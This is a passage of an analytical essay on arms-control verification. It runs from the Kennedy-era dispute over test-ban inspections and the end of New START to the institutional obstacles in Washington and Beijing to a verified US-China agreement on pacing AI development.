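Khrushchev usually offered three inspections and regarded any more as spying. In late 1961, his government withdrew even that offer. A misunderstanding made matters worse a year later, after the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept the supposed offer, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Kennedy had to correct him.

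The American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose ten of these were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of exposing at least one test, seven would have a 53 percent chance, and 20 would have a 90 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3, 7 and 20 percent. Inspectors could have improved these odds by using intelligence to choose where to look. But nobody could calculate whether a 27 percent risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much a few small undetected explosions would matter.

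American officials disagreed about whether a nuclear test ban was worth the risk. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought the country would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. They also argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could preserve American nuclear superiority, an objection that more inspections would not have answered.

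Khrushchev also had a security reason for his position. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, he refused to allow any inspections, so by then a compromise on five inspections would not have produced a comprehensive ban. Ten days later, the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

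The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its own monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the development of new warheads, because both superpowers tested them underground.

### Two uses of the same doubt

A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1958, the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, argued that the Soviet Union could hide its tests this way. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates, explains that the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable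 to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test and what a cheater would suffer if caught.

Supporters also had political uses for verification. President Eisenhower wanted inspectors partly because they would put qualified Western observers inside a closed society. In 1962, Kennedy considered agreeing to a British plan for fewer inspections because he expected Moscow to reject it and take the blame.

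Gallagher finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. One likely reason is that when a president promises near-perfect detection to win over doubters, opponents can use that standard to argue against any treaty.

The official US standard for verification has changed with the administration. In the 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspections, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains. The second SALT agreement and a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests fell short of the new standard. *The politics of verification* (*Science & Global Security*, 1993) accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting uncertainties in American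 monitoring as a fatal flaw.

Strict demands for verification are not always a pretext for refusing an agreement. The Soviet Union hid a germ weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. A fair test of critics' sincerity is whether they accept an agreement once it meets their demands. The Reagan administration did so in 1987, when it signed the INF Treaty with on-site inspections.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, and George W. Bush attacked it as impossible to verify or enforce. By the early 2000s, instruments could very probably detect any test above one kiloton, but critics could still object that smaller tests might go undetected. They also argued that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads, an objection that better monitoring would not resolve.

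### When upheaval helps

When politics blocks a technically possible agreement, a change in politics might unblock it. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic upheaval makes arms control more likely because it leaves other governments less sure what to expect. By upheaval she means events that might alter foreign policy, such as a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest. An observer can apply her argument without knowing whether the new leader is better than the old one.

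The following example uses invented payoffs to show how this could work. Arland decides how to deal with Borland based on how likely it thinks Borland is to cheat.

| Arland's choice | Payoff if Borland complies | Payoff if Borland cheats | Best when the chance of cheating is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informal restraint** | 10 | −30 | Below 5% |
| **Written agreement with light reporting** | 9 | −12 | 5 to 25% |
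| **Agreement with inspections** | 6 | −3 | 25 to 67% |
| **No restraint** | 0 | 0 | Above 67% |

Suppose Borland has been a reliable partner, and Arland sees only a 3 percent chance that Borland will cheat. Informal restraint is then enough for Arland. If a new government in Borland raises that estimate to 20 percent, Arland will want a written agreement with regular reports. Vaynman calls this path "hedging".

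If Borland has been an enemy and Arland sees a 90 percent chance that it will cheat, no agreement is worth signing. If a change of leader lowers that estimate to 60 percent, an agreement with inspections becomes worthwhile, even though Arland still thinks Borland will probably cheat. Vaynman calls this "risking".

Vaynman's opening case is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to settle the remaining issues, with verification at the top of the list. They argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty. But the Americans also had good evidence that Soviet policy had changed, since Moscow had offered to open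 its missile plants, so real reform could explain the treaty equally well.

New START is a similar case. Dmitry Medvedev became Russia's president in 2008 and Barack Obama took office in 2009. In April 2010 they signed a treaty with extensive inspections, much as the "risking" path predicts. However, the previous START treaty was due to expire in December 2009, which gave both governments a reason to negotiate regardless of who led them.

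Vaynman tests her theory against her catalogue of past agreements and claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average. Even a large average effect would leave most upheavals without an agreement. If rivals signed agreements in 2 percent of calm years and 4 percent of turbulent ones, upheaval would double the rate, but 96 percent of turbulent years would still pass without one. Counting agreements also overstates how much restraint increases, because states that hedge often write down limits they already followed.

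Changes of leadership have also ended agreements. Hitler openly abandoned the Versailles limits, and President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal that his predecessor had signed. A US-Chinese channel on AI, opened in Geneva in May 2024, ended with the next change of administration in Washington.

Vaynman's theory explains why states sign agreements, not why they keep them, so these cases don't refute it. But the example above suggests why upheaval may be more dangerous after an agreement is signed. A state that already relies on inspections is unsure about its rival, so a new shock can easily change its estimate enough that the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Upheaval can also change what a government itself wants, which monitoring its rival can't prevent.

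### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, carried by no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. To win Senate approval of the treaty in 2010, Obama promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the American nuclear weapons complex.

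The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In early 2021, they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States wanted inspections to resume. Russia refused in August 2022, arguing that Western sanctions and flight restrictions would prevent its inspectors from working in the United States.

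President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He complained that NATO had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and that the Americans now wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites. The fear that inspections could help an enemy, which underlies the transparency-security trade-off, was not absurd during a war. But Russia had accepted the same inspections for nine years, and the war had since changed its political relationship with the United States.

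Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it had stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped sharing its own in response. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspectors it could not count the warheads on each missile. American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could not be sure.

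In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to continue the limits, and Trump called for a better, modernised treaty. Washington has wanted China to join such a treaty, but China refuses to negotiate over its much smaller arsenal.

No binding treaty has replaced New START. The United States and Russia still have their hotline and a separate agreement to notify each other of missile launches, and in February they agreed to resume high-level military contacts. Otherwise, each has to rely on its own satellites and spies to monitor the other.

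### Who could block an AI agreement in Washington?

An AI agreement would need support from officials with very different interests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who make policy.

In Washington, the most experienced testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. AI companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for now.

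The National Security Agency has far more influence. It belongs to the Defense Department, its director also leads US Cyber Command, and it both defends networks and breaks into foreign ones. Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role in assessing new models. The agency could help detect Chinese cheating, but it would have reason to oppose any inspection that might reveal its own tools. The Treasury leads the talks with China because of Secretary Bessent's role in trade negotiations, but it has only a small staff for the task.

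The U.S. Senate can block a treaty because approval takes a two-thirds vote. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) argues that supporters therefore have to persuade senators who are sceptical of nuclear disarmament that the test ban serves American security. It also argues that the treaty's 1999 defeat was avoidable. A president can make a less formal deal without a Senate vote, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

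Congress also controls budgets and the laws that would require companies to admit inspectors. An August letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) insisted that the executive keep Congress fully informed when it uses export controls, and warned that unpredictable limits on access to American models would drive customers away. Senators who want more oversight may therefore still oppose limits that they think would end the United States' lead.

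### What the companies want

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Verification is meant to solve this problem, though the statement doesn't mention it by name. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support as companies, according to the newsletter *7/28*.

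Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* interprets the request as a call for verification technology. Amodo, a hardware firm, has an interest in that reading because it works on such technology. It is building a pilot system that repeats computations from a rack of Nvidia chips to check what they did. Its engineers say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

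AI companies are unreliable allies for an agreement with China. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate next, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". One Chinese researcher pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open-source models.

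From Beijing's point of view, a slowdown in AI development combined with chip controls could lock in the American lead. That makes mutual restraint less valuable to China, no matter how well inspectors can verify it.

Commercial pressure also works against agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

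David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. By early December, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks's suspicion is a reasonable warning about how legislators write the rules, but a weaker argument against verification itself, because a check on the very largest training runs would not affect most start-ups.

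### Who decides in Beijing?

China has no single body that can both judge the risks of advanced AI and speak for the government. The Cyberspace Administration approves public AI services, the planning commission directs investment in data centres, and the security ministries handle hacking and espionage. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but can't give orders to any of them.

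China's armed forces have their own channel to the top leadership and their own units that watch for useful commercial AI, so they could object to inspections without the country's diplomats knowing much about it. The legislature is unlikely to be an obstacle, because it doesn't defy the party leadership. According to Asia Society, the important question is which officials can explain AI risks to Xi in terms that matter to him. It names Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as a possible key figure because he helps oversee both national security and the internet regulator.

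CAISI has no obvious counterpart in China, where the main AI safety association is a network of universities and institutes rather than a government agency. Asia Society argues that such gaps can prevent cooperation even when both leaders want it. But the gaps may delay cooperation more often than they prevent it. For example, the Pentagon created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a month after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, and the agency was ready when inspections began that summer.

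Institutions that expect to lose from the limit are harder to win over. Kennedy gained the Joint Chiefs' support by letting underground tests continue, and Obama won votes for New START by promising money for nuclear weapons. The obvious equivalent for AI would be to exempt military data centres. Both countries' armed forces would probably welcome this, but each country could then move a forbidden training run into the exempt centres, where foreign inspectors would not be allowed.
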